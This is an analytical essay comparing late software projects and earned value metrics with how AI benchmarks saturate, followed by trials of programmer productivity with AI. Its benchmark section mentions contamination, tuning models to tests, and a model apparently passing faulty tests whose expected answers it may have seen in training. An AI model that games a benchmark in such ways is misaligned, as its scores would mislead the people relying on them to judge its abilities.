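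Researchers call this pattern the 90 percent syndrome. Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, argued that it occurs when managers underestimate the job and also can't see how much of it the team has finished.

His evidence is a computer simulation of software development, which *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1990) describes in more detail. The simulation has more than 100 causal links between hiring, programming, progress reports and planning, and he based it on a field study of project managers in five organizations. He then checked it against a project at NASA, which was not one of the five, to write software that would process data from the DE-A satellite and control which way it pointed. The simulation closely reproduced how the project went.

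| | Planned | Actual | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (source instructions) | 16,000 | 24,400 | 53% |
| Effort (person-days) | 1,100 | 2,200 | 100% |
| Schedule (working days) | 320 | 380 | 19% |

The planners had missed about a third of the program. Abdel-Hamid considers this typical, because people planning software think of its main functions and overlook the rest, such as help messages and error handling.

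It is hard to see how complete a half-written program is, so programmers often estimate it by dividing the time spent by the time budgeted. When the DE-A team had worked 990 of its 1,100 budgeted person-days, this method put the project at 90 percent complete. The project eventually took 2,200 person-days, so it was actually 45 percent complete. A manager who relied on the first figure would have expected another 110 person-days of work, when 1,210 remained. Abdel-Hamid calls such status reports "an echo of the original plan" because the percentage rises as time is spent, whatever the team achieves.

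The team found the missing work as it went along, but managers seldom revise an estimate for a small addition. In Abdel-Hamid's example, a ten-day task discovered at the start of a 2,000-day project doesn't change the estimate, but the same task would force a new one if only 20 days remained. Small additions therefore accumulate outside the estimate until late in the project, when the team can see how much work is left and the reported percentage stalls at 80 or 90.

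DE-A finished only 19 percent late because NASA needed the software to be final 90 days before the satellite's launch, so managers added many staff near the end rather than let the schedule slip further. Most of the extra effort went into unplanned work. When Abdel-Hamid reran the simulation with the correct project size from the start and a budget of 1,900 person-days, the project took 234 fewer person-days. Discovering the work late therefore accounted for only about a fifth of the 1,100 person-day overrun.

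Estimates also change the projects they describe. Abdel-Hamid simulated DE-A with two other starting budgets, both with a deadline of 237 days. With a budget of 1,305 person-days, the project took 2,588 person-days and 316 days, and with 3,500, it took 3,516 person-days and 243 days. The second estimate looks almost perfect partly because the managers hired enough people to use it up. An accurate estimate is therefore weak evidence that the estimator understood the job.

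A simulation that matches one project shows that these two causes can produce the syndrome, but not that they usually do. Ford and Sterman (1999), in *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, object that projects also stall when their size is clear and stable from the start. In their example, a company planned to develop a semiconductor chip in 34 weeks, but by then reported progress had reached only 79 percent. Straight-line extrapolation would have predicted nine more weeks, but the team had to redo large parts of the work twice and needed 47 more.

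Ford and Sterman attribute such cases to hidden rework. A team counts a faulty design as finished and passes it on, and another team finds the fault months later. Engineers also conceal faults they know about, hoping that someone else will have to admit to a delay first. In Ford and Sterman's simulation, concealing faults and running more stages of a project at the same time both made the syndrome worse. A manager at one company told them that products took 225 percent of the planned time on average, with a standard deviation of 85 percent.

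### How earned value works

A manager can avoid Abdel-Hamid's problem by counting finished work instead of effort. Earned value, which the US Defense Department has required from large contractors since the 1960s, does this by giving each piece of work a budget in advance. When the contractor finishes a piece, the project "earns" that budget, whatever the piece actually cost.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) explains the method with a railway example. A contractor agrees to lay four miles of track in four weeks for $4 million. After three weeks, the contractor has spent $2 million and laid one mile. The project is 75 percent complete measured by time, 50 percent by money, but only 25 percent by track laid. Someone who compared only spending against the plan would think the project was under budget, because the plan allowed for $3 million by then.

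Earned value uses three amounts:

- planned value, the budget for the work due by now: $3 million
- earned value, the budget for the work finished by now: $1 million
- actual cost, the money spent by now: $2 million

Two ratios follow from them:

cost performance index = earned value ÷ actual cost = 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5

schedule performance index = earned value ÷ planned value = 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33

At this rate, each dollar buys 50 cents' worth of planned work, so the railway will cost $4 million ÷ 0.5, or $8 million. It will take 4 ÷ 0.33, or 12 weeks.

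The forecast is sensible because the miles of track are alike. The first mile is a fair sample of the other three, and equal gains in the percentage represent equal amounts of work. If the last mile crossed a river and needed a bridge, counting miles would be misleading. The planners could correct for this by giving that mile a budget of $3 million, so that it counted three times as much as each of the others. GAO notes that earned value can use such weights to combine cabling, sheet metal and design work in one total. The accuracy of that total depends on how accurate the budgets are.

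DE-A shows what happens when budgets leave out some of the work. Suppose its managers had used earned value and measured progress by counting instructions. After the first 16,000, they would have recorded the project as 100 percent complete with a third of the program still to write. If every instruction took the project's average effort, the team would have used about 1,440 person-days by then, for a cost index of 0.76. From early on, the managers could have seen that each instruction took 31 percent more effort than planned. But they would have predicted a total effort of 1,440 person-days instead of 2,200, because the other 8,400 instructions weren't in the plan.

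### Why a late project ends with a perfect schedule index

Warburton (2010), in *The time dependence of CPI and SPI for software projects*, gives a simple example of the schedule index. If a team planned to complete four deliverables by today and has completed three, the index is 0.75. Below 1, the project is behind schedule. However, the index returns to 1 when a late project finishes, as it does on GAO's railway if the contractor keeps laying a mile every three weeks:

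| Week | Miles laid | Miles planned | Schedule index | Earned schedule | Time-based index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 week | 0.33 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 2 weeks | 0.33 |
| 9 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 3 weeks | 0.33 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 4 weeks | 0.33 |

The plan ends in week 4, so planned value stays at four miles from then on. The schedule index then equals the share of the track that the contractor has laid, which has to reach 1 eventually. The index triples even though the contractor's pace never improves. *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts* (Petter, Ritschel and White, 2015) cites earlier research for the claim that the index stops being useful when a contract is about two thirds complete.

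In 2003 Walt Lipke proposed a remedy called earned schedule. It is the time by which the plan called for the work done so far, rather than the amount of work planned by today. In week 9 the contractor has laid three miles, which the plan called for by week 3, so the earned schedule is 3 weeks. The time-based index is earned schedule divided by actual time, or 3 ÷ 9 = 0.33. It stays at 0.33 to the end, and the railway does take three times as long as planned.

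Crumrine, Ritschel and White (2014), in *Earned Schedule 10 Years Later*, compared the two indexes using 1,087 progress reports from 64 finished contracts for US military aircraft. They counted a contract as having a problem only if its index stayed below 0.90 for several reporting periods in a row, to exclude brief dips. The table shows how many contracts had a low index at each stage.

| Share of contract complete | Schedule index below 0.90 | Time-based index below 0.90 |
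|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 20 |
| 40% | 11 | 17 |
| 50% | 4 | 11 |
| 60% | 5 | 14 |
| 80% | 2 | 15 |
| 90% | 1 | 20 |

At 90 percent complete, a manager would have seen one contract in trouble with the standard index and 20 with the time-based index. The standard index therefore fails at the stage where the 90 percent syndrome is supposed to appear.

Crumrine and colleagues also found that the time-based index was closer to the contract's final schedule result in 58 percent of the reports and the standard index in 37 percent, with ties in the rest. On avionics contracts, which involve a lot of software, the split was narrower, at 51 to 44 percent. The comparison is biased toward the time-based index, which by definition equals planned duration divided by actual duration at the end of a contract. Still, *Stability and accuracy of deterministic project duration forecasting methods*, a wider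 comparison of earned value formulas, also found a variant of earned schedule to be the most accurate.

Lipke's remedy corrects the arithmetic but still measures progress against the same plan, so it would not have revealed the 8,400 instructions missing from DE-A's plan. Neither index shows which task is holding up the others. A contractor can earn a lot of value on tasks that could have waited while one late part delays the whole aircraft. Program offices usually look for such parts by tracing the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that determines the finish date. Crumrine and colleagues wanted to compare earned schedule with this method but couldn't, because contractors reported earned value in much less detail than the analysis needs.

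### Guessed percentages and unusable work

A railway contractor can measure how much track has been laid, but someone has to judge how much of an unfinished design is done. *Earned Value Assessment and the Percent Complete Technique* (2013), by the consultancy Humphreys & Associates, describes managers who gave their best guess of progress each month, often for long tasks. Near the end they would realise that their guesses had been too high, sometimes when it was too late to fix the problem.

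Many projects responded with a "90 percent rule", under which a manager could claim at most 90 percent of a task's value before finishing it. According to Humphreys & Associates, the rule did little good. It can even cause the stall it was meant to prevent, because a task stays at 90 percent whether it needs one more day or six more months.

Smaller tasks help more. One large contractor limits tasks of this kind to three months or 1,000 hours of labour, and credits them as at most 75 percent complete until they are finished. If a project has 200 equal tasks and ten are open, wrong guesses about those ten can move the total by at most 5 percentage points. Humphreys & Associates also recommends agreeing in advance on objective criteria for each part of a task, with a budget for each part. The strictest option is the 0/100 rule, which gives no credit until a task is finished.

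Even when a team is credited accurately for finished tasks, it may have produced nothing useful. *Questioning the value of "Earned Value Management" on IT projects* (Dr. Dobb's, 2008) describes a hypothetical software team that earns 14 percent of its project's value when the client accepts the requirements, and reaches 20 percent with the architecture and 33 percent with the detailed design. Its funding runs out at 65 percent, with programming about three quarters done. Senior managers ask the team to ship what it has, but several critical components don't exist yet and testing would take months more, so the company gets nothing for its money.

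The example is invented, and its author favours agile development, in which teams deliver a working version every few weeks. Dr. Dobb's concedes that earned value is better than nothing, and that it can show whether a team is keeping to its budget and schedule if the original plan was good. But it objects that software plans are rarely good because clients don't know at the start what they want, which is the same problem as Abdel-Hamid's missing instructions.

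### The case for earned value

Defenders of earned value reply that managers often ignore it when it would have helped. *Value Cost Management Report to Evaluate the Contractor's Estimate at Completion* (Christensen, 1999) gives the example of the A-12, a bomber for the US Navy. By April 1990 the contractors had spent $1.95 billion on work budgeted at $1.49 billion. They were already $459 million over budget with 37 percent of the work done. Yet they predicted a final overrun of only $354 million, which meant finishing the remaining work $105 million under budget.

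The A-12 contractors' cost index was 0.76. At that rate the aircraft would have cost $5.3 billion, compared with the $4.4 billion they predicted. A Navy analyst had given the program office higher estimates, but the program manager reported a lower one. The defense secretary cancelled the A-12 in January 1991, complaining that nobody could tell him what it would cost. Because of the cancellation, nobody found out which estimate was right.

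Finished contracts provide a better test. Christensen's *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts* examined 64 of them, a different set from the aircraft contracts above. The average final overrun was larger than the average overrun at every stage from 10 to 70 percent complete, so contractors who were over budget rarely recovered. The average overrun to date grew by about two percentage points with each tenth of the work, so late work must have overrun more than early work. But the overruns started early and grew steadily, whereas Cargill's rule suggests they would appear in the last tenth.

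Christensen and Heise, in *Cost Performance Index Stability*, examined how early the cost index becomes stable, meaning that its highest and lowest values from then on differ by less than 0.2. It was stable from 20 percent complete in 134 of 155 defense contracts, and from 50 percent complete in 153. When the index changed, it usually got worse. A manager whose index is 0.8 early in a contract therefore has little reason to expect it to reach 1.

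These results also limit how badly the last part of these contracts could have gone. Suppose a contract is exactly on budget when it is 90 percent complete. If the last tenth costs nine times its budget, as in Cargill's rule, the final index is 100 ÷ 180, or 0.56. Only two of the 155 contracts had swings of 0.2 or more after the halfway point, so almost none could have ended that badly. But if the last tenth costs three times its budget, the final index is 100 ÷ 120, or 0.83, and the contract still counts as stable, so a fairly bad ending would not have shown up in Christensen and Heise's results.

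They acknowledge that the index is stable because it is cumulative. The longer a contract has run, the less a new month can change the index, even when current performance is erratic. When they calculated it from only the latest three months of data, it was stable after the halfway point in just 6 percent of contracts. With six months of data, it was stable in 32 percent.

Other researchers turned the finding into a general "stability rule", often with a different definition. Petter and colleagues tested three versions on 209 defense contracts from 1987 to 2012. By the original definition, 83 percent of contracts had a stable cost index from 20 percent complete, much as Christensen and Heise had found. But a forecaster cares more whether today's index is close to the final one. When Petter and colleagues required the two to be within 0.10, only 56 percent of the contracts passed. By this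 stricter test, the time-based schedule index settled later than the cost index, and four fifths of the contracts had a stable schedule index only from about 75 percent complete.

Production contracts had more stable cost indexes than development contracts for much of their duration, at least by the original definition. As in the railway example, past costs are a better guide when the remaining work is similar. The cost of building 20 aircraft gives a rough estimate for the next 20, but the cost of designing the wings is less useful for predicting the cost of designing the radar. *Analyzing Stability of Estimates at Completion* cites a 1996 study by Christensen with a similar result. Forecasts based on the index came within 10 percent of the final cost from the halfway point for contracts in general, and from 60 percent complete for development contracts.

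Outside defense the evidence is weaker. Petter and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which Kym Henderson and Ofer Zwikael examined 45 information technology and construction projects in Britain, Israel and Australia. The projects' cost indexes often became stable only after the projects were 80 percent complete, too late to be much use for forecasting.

The defense results may also be too favourable. Petter and colleagues started with 822 contracts and removed 165 whose managers had reset the budget, because a reset also restarts the indexes. The removed contracts are likely to include some whose original plans had failed badly. A manager who applies the stability rule to a current contract can't tell in advance whether it, too, will need a new budget.

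### Which of these faults a benchmark score can share

Unlike DE-A's percent complete, a benchmark score counts solved tasks, so spending more money or computing power raises it only if the model solves more of them. Most benchmarks also follow the 0/100 rule, and when a program checks the answers, nobody can count an unfinished task as 90 percent done. When people or other models judge open-ended work, the scores can be as subjective as a manager's guess.

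Benchmarks can leave out necessary work, just as project plans can, if their tasks cover only some stages of an attack. A project manager eventually discovers the missing work because the satellite can't fly without it, but a benchmark's designers may never notice what they left out, since no one has to carry out the attack to finish the benchmark.

Unequal tasks are a bigger problem for benchmarks than for earned value. Planners can budget more for a bridge than for a mile of ordinary track, but most benchmarks give every task the same weight, so the last 20 points can take much more or much less time than any earlier 20.

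A model can also score high but fail at an essential step of an attack, much as the imaginary company in Dr. Dobb's had an earned value of 65 percent and nothing to ship. But an attacker may need help with only one difficult step, whereas a client usually needs the whole product. A model that can help with that step is useful to the attacker even if its score is low.

The fault in the schedule index also appears when people compare benchmark scores near the maximum. Suppose a forecaster predicted that models would reach 100 percent by June, and the best score in December is 97. Dividing 97 by 100 makes the forecast look nearly right, and it will look perfect once a model scores 100, even if that takes another two years. As Lipke proposed for projects, the forecaster should instead compare the date models reached each score with the date predicted for it.

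Finally, the forecaster's formula averages progress over the whole period, much as a cumulative cost index does. In the invented benchmark from the beginning, models gained 80 points in four years. If the yearly gains were 30, 25, 15 and 10 points, the remaining 20 points would take two years at the latest pace. If the gains came in the opposite order, they would take eight months. The formula gives one year in both cases.

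## How quickly AI benchmarks have filled up

Under Cargill's rule, the last 10% of a software project takes as long as the first 90%. Published benchmark scores show whether AI models also take as long to gain the last ten points as the first 90.

### Five benchmarks and a straight line

The table covers five well-known benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that non-experts can't answer them even with a web search. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix real programming issues, and automatic tests check the result. The two ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath.

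The last column extends a straight line through the two earlier scores in each row.

| Benchmark | Passed 10% | Passed 50% | Passed 90% | Straight-line date for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | May 2020 (20%) | November 2024 (56%) | December 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 (39%) | March 2024 (50%) | November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) | Spring 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified | April 2024 (22%) | October 2024 (53%) | April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | Mid-2025 |
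| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2025 (16%) | December 2025 (54%) | Not by late April 2026 (85%) | May 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | October 2025 (13%) | After March 2026 (38%) | By September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | January 2027 |

The 10 percent mark means little on GPQA Diamond, because random guessing scores 25 percent. The first GPQA Diamond score is GPT-4's from when the benchmark was released. The first SWE-bench Verified score comes from a system that predates the benchmark and was tested on the same tasks as part of a larger set.

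The straight-line forecast for ARC-AGI-1 was more than three years too late. For four years the best results came from programs written specially for the puzzles, while general language models did badly. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5 percent in 2024. In December of that year o3, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 76 percent, and 88 percent with far more computing power. The forecasts for GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified were too early, by about six and nine months. FrontierMath scores seem to have risen faster than the line, but the benchmark's designers corrected many of its problems along the way, which makes the comparison doubtful.

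On ARC-AGI-2, the line was about right until progress slowed. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* gives GPT-5.5's score as 85.0 percent, only 0.4 points above the previous leader, Gemini 3 Deep Think. But the price per task fell sevenfold, from $13.62 for Deep Think to $1.87 for GPT-5.5. The score doesn't reflect that drop, which matters a good deal to an attacker who wants to make many attempts.

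The table probably leaves out some benchmarks that filled up more slowly, because people keep following a benchmark if models are improving on it.

### The last ten points

GPQA Diamond has the longest record above 90 percent. Between 50 and 90 percent, models gained about two points a month, a pace that would have taken them to 100 in the spring of 2026. But on September 1 the best score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* was still 95.45 percent (189 of 198 questions), from a February version of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers' own figures also rose slowly, from 93.2 percent in December 2025 to 94.4 percent in March 2026, according to There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*.

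In Vals AI's ranking, the second and third models scored less than a point below the first, and chance alone moves scores in that range by about 1.5 points. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

By contrast, OpenAI's 98 percent for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4 left only one problem unsolved. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that the model had solved that one too by September 22, about three weeks later. ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the earlier puzzles with unfamiliar interactive games, filled up even faster. The best models scored below 1 percent when it came out in March 2026, and OpenAI gave Astra's score in September as 99.9 percent.

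### Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

Some scores stop short of 100 percent because the benchmark has faulty problems. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix this. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and kept 500. Many of those were still faulty. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve, which found that 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct fixes. A test might, for example, require a function name that the task description never mentions.

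That makes about 82 faulty problems out of 500. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent. For a while this seemed to explain the curve, because the best models stayed near 80 percent in the winter of 2025–26. Then Anthropic reported 94 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, so the model must have passed at least 50 of the faulty problems. It may have guessed what the tests required. It may also have seen the original fixes during training, as OpenAI had found other leading models had for some of the tasks.

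OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI then began a similar audit of the benchmark's flaws.

FrontierMath had even more errors. In June 2026 its designers released a second version after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and seven removed problems out of the original 50 in Tier 4. If each of those 19 errors made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62 percent on the old version. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38 percent in March would then have been 61 percent of the highest possible score, much closer to the maximum than it appeared. Some of the errors were probably harmless,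 so the highest possible score was likely above 62 percent.

Applying the correction to the table, by dividing the October and March scores by 0.62, moves the date when the straight line reaches 90 percent from January 2027 to late June 2026. Models passed 90 percent sometime between March and September, which may have been before or after that date. FrontierMath is therefore weak evidence for a fast finish, although the last problem was solved quickly.

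### Contamination and tuning to the test

Other problems, such as contamination, make scores too high. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data, so the model can remember an answer instead of working it out. Esposito and Zhang argue that easy questions are more likely to leak than hard ones, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer people copy them. If so, contamination makes a score rise too quickly at first and then slow down when mostly hard questions remain.

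It is hard to establish how much prior access to problems inflates benchmark scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the first version, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, five of them from the held-back set. It therefore solved a quarter of the problems OpenAI had not seen and about a tenth of those it had, the opposite of what cheating would produce. The numbers are small, though, and the result is weak evidence about later models.

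A model can also get the right answer in a way the designers did not intend. GPT-5.4 solved one Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. The rules allow web searches, but the problem turned out to be easier than its place in the hardest tier suggests.

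Developers can also tune a model to the kind of question a benchmark asks without using the questions themselves. This is hard to prove from outside. One sign would be much higher scores on famous benchmarks than on others, and Astra shows this to some extent. It came out with nearly full marks on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, but Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 points on a general index, the same as OpenAI's previous model and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. One innocent explanation is that Astra may have improved most at mathematics and puzzles, which make up a small part of that index.

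### A study of 60 benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked at 60 text-based benchmarks and judged 29 of them to have high or very high saturation.

They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models can't be told apart statistically and are close to the benchmark's ceiling. To measure this, they take the gap between the best model and the fifth best, and compare it with the chance error in that gap:

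saturation index = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error)²)

The index is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards zero as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high and 0.9 or more as very high, and 14 of the benchmarks scored very high.

Akhtar and colleagues' index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models bunched together at 40 percent would count as saturated. The result therefore doesn't mean that models are close to full marks on half of all benchmarks.

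The index also depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Benchmarks in the sample range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands. To keep the largest from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Suppose the best model solves 90 percent of 400 tasks and the fifth best solves 85 percent. Their method treats the 400 tasks as 20, which gives a standard error of ten points and an index of 0.79, so the benchmark counts as saturated. With the ordinary formula, the standard error is 2.3 points and the index is 0.01. When they applied the ordinary formula to their own data, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order, but only 18 percent stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories. The finding that nearly half are saturated is therefore much less reliable than the ranking, which is fairly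 solid.

A benchmark's age and its number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43 percent were already saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old. That difference was not statistically significant by itself, but it means many benchmarks were saturated within two years. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

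Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Open-ended questions showed no clear advantage over multiple choice. Akhtar and colleagues found that multilingual benchmarks were less saturated but also 16 months younger on average, which may explain the difference. Keeping the test questions private showed no clear benefit either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, too few to rule one out.

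Two thirds of the benchmarks had documented faults, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or contamination. The benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated than the rest, but they were also older, so people have had more time to find their faults.

### Open problems in mathematics

All these benchmarks consist of questions that someone could already answer. Open mathematical problems are a better test of whether AI takes longest to solve the hardest tasks, because everyone who has tried to solve them has failed.

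In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro attempted a set of open problems collected by Epoch and solved none of them. By early December, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on November 20 with internal Claude models.

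djbinder found no evidence that AI disproportionately solved problems that needed only a counterexample, which a computer can find by searching. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of people's results from the previous decade. The AI share was about the same in OpenAI's release of October 6, for which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among 372 results.

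That release also gives some idea of whether famous problems take longer to solve than obscure ones. OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, made progress on 9 percent of them, and fully solved about 6 percent. The results covered 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems rate as the most important in mathematics, or 18 percent. If all 500 were on OpenAI's list, the model did about twice as well on the important problems as on the rest. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, very roughly $100 to $1,000.

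A problem can be famous or important without being especially difficult. A famous problem has a large literature that a model can use, while an obscure one may be open only because nobody has done the preliminary work. But a problem that many mathematicians discuss and none has solved for decades is clearly hard for people, and a third of these were solved within months of models mastering FrontierMath's hardest tier. A forecaster who expected models to spend years on open problems after finishing the benchmarks would have been badly wrong.

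The count is still weak evidence about the last tenth of the problems. Sixty-eight of the 100 were still open, and these may include a few that take far longer to solve than all the others.

### How well the software comparison holds

The comparison with late software projects fits the last few points of a benchmark better than the earlier gains, but even for those last points, the causes are often different.

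Both software teams and AI models tend to do the easy parts first, which fits the models' slow progress on the last part of GPQA Diamond. "Easy" here has to mean easy for the models, because ARC-AGI-1 was easy for people from the beginning, yet models were stuck on it for years and then finished it quickly.

Faults found late in a software project add work that the plan didn't allow for, whereas wrong answer keys found in a benchmark reduce the work left for models, which had already solved those questions or could never have solved them. Undiscovered faults in a benchmark therefore tend to make models look further from finishing it than they are.

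Benchmark designers keep writing harder versions, and the best score on the current benchmark drops each time. SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks that replaced an easier one called GLUE, lasted 18 months before models beat the human score, as Esposito and Zhang recount. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a successor to FrontierMath made up of 68 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them unsolved in August 2026. In the spring of 2026, the best models scored 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and less than 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The models had not become less capable, and a harder test does not make a dangerous act harder to carry out.

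A project manager might add a few dozen people near the end of a project, but AI developers multiply their computing power again and again. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied about 7,000 models whose weights are public. For each amount of computing power used in initial training, they estimated the score the best models reach. The scores followed an S-curve in the logarithm of computing power, so each tenfold increase moves models the same distance along the curve. As long as developers keep multiplying their computing power, the last part of a benchmark doesn't have to drag on like the end of a project with a team of fixed size.

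In the same study, newer models did little better on four of the six benchmarks than older ones trained with the same computing power. Better methods raised scores much only on mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on following instructions. If spending slowed, the last few points on a benchmark could therefore take a long time to gain, as the last part of a software project often does. This applies at least to the kinds of model that Zhang and colleagues examined, most of which are well behind the best.

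Scores are also harder to exaggerate than a programmer's claim to be "90 percent done". Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA Diamond scores with its own tests of the same models. Google had reported 86.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch measured 84.8 percent. Mistral had reported 48.6 percent for one of its models, and Epoch measured 51.3 percent. Neither difference is larger than chance error. Contamination can still inflate the developers' scores and Epoch's equally, since Epoch uses the same questions.

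Finally, one advance can solve many tasks at once, whereas programmers mostly finish a project piece by piece. Reasoning models were something close to such an advance for ARC-AGI-1. A policymaker who saw ARC-AGI-3 scores below 1 percent in March 2026 and assumed there were years to prepare would have had less than six months.

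## Trials that compare benchmark scores with real work

How quickly benchmark scores approach 100% matters only if they reflect what people can do with the model outside the test. Researchers check this with uplift studies, which measure how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who may use AI, so other differences between the groups tend to even out. Uplift studies test whether a full score coincides with the threshold (Assumption 2) and whether the benchmark's tasks cover what makes the capability dangerous (Assumption 4).

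### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial of this kind. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects had about 1.1 million lines of code each. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

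The programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39 and 38 percent, respectively.

These forecasts looked reasonable given the benchmarks. In a March 2026 note, METR (2026) recalls that the best models of the time could solve 40 to 52 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. But a model that solves many tasks can still waste a programmer's time. Suppose a task takes *T* hours by hand. The programmer first spends *c* hours prompting the model and checking its work, and has to start again by hand if the model fails. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, then

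expected time with AI = *c* + (1 − *p*) × *T*

If a programmer has to do the whole task by hand whenever the model fails, AI saves time on average only when the model's success rate is higher than the time spent prompting and checking divided by the time the task takes without AI. For a two-hour task with 45 minutes of prompting and checking, the model has to succeed more than 37.5 percent of the time. The work takes 12.5 percent less time on average if the model succeeds half the time, and 12.5 percent more if it succeeds a quarter of the time. In METR's trial, programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

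Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their code very well. The projects were large and complex. The models were unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. This breakdown is speculative, as Becker and colleagues warn, because the study had only 16 programmers.

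The benchmark score overstated how much the models helped these programmers, but it may not have overstated how much they would help an attacker. Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and attackers seldom know a target's code as well as its maintainers do.

### Why the second trial was harder to interpret

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these results in February:

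| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR described the second result as "a speedup of -18%", an easily misread way of saying that tasks took 18 percent less time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that the estimate for the original programmers was "essentially unchanged", which would be true only if the 18 percent were a slowdown.

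Both newer intervals include zero, and METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than its estimates. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

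Missing tasks can hide most of the time AI saves. If AI saves 4 percent of the time on seven of ten equally long tasks and 50 percent on the other three, the average saving is about 18 percent, but a programmer who submits only the first seven will show a saving of 4 percent. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* puts the overall saving in METR's data at 6 percent. This estimate rises to 20 percent under assumptions about the missing tasks and programmers that deliberately favour AI. The first trial may have had the same problem on a smaller scale. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

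Other kinds of evidence have their own faults. METR, which ran a survey in May 2026, calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" (METR, 2026). A survey would have shown a speedup in the first trial, which measured a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 programmers. Individual programmers got more done, but code review time and the number of bugs grew several times faster than their output. Because nobody assigned AI use at random, these data can't show how much of either change AI caused.

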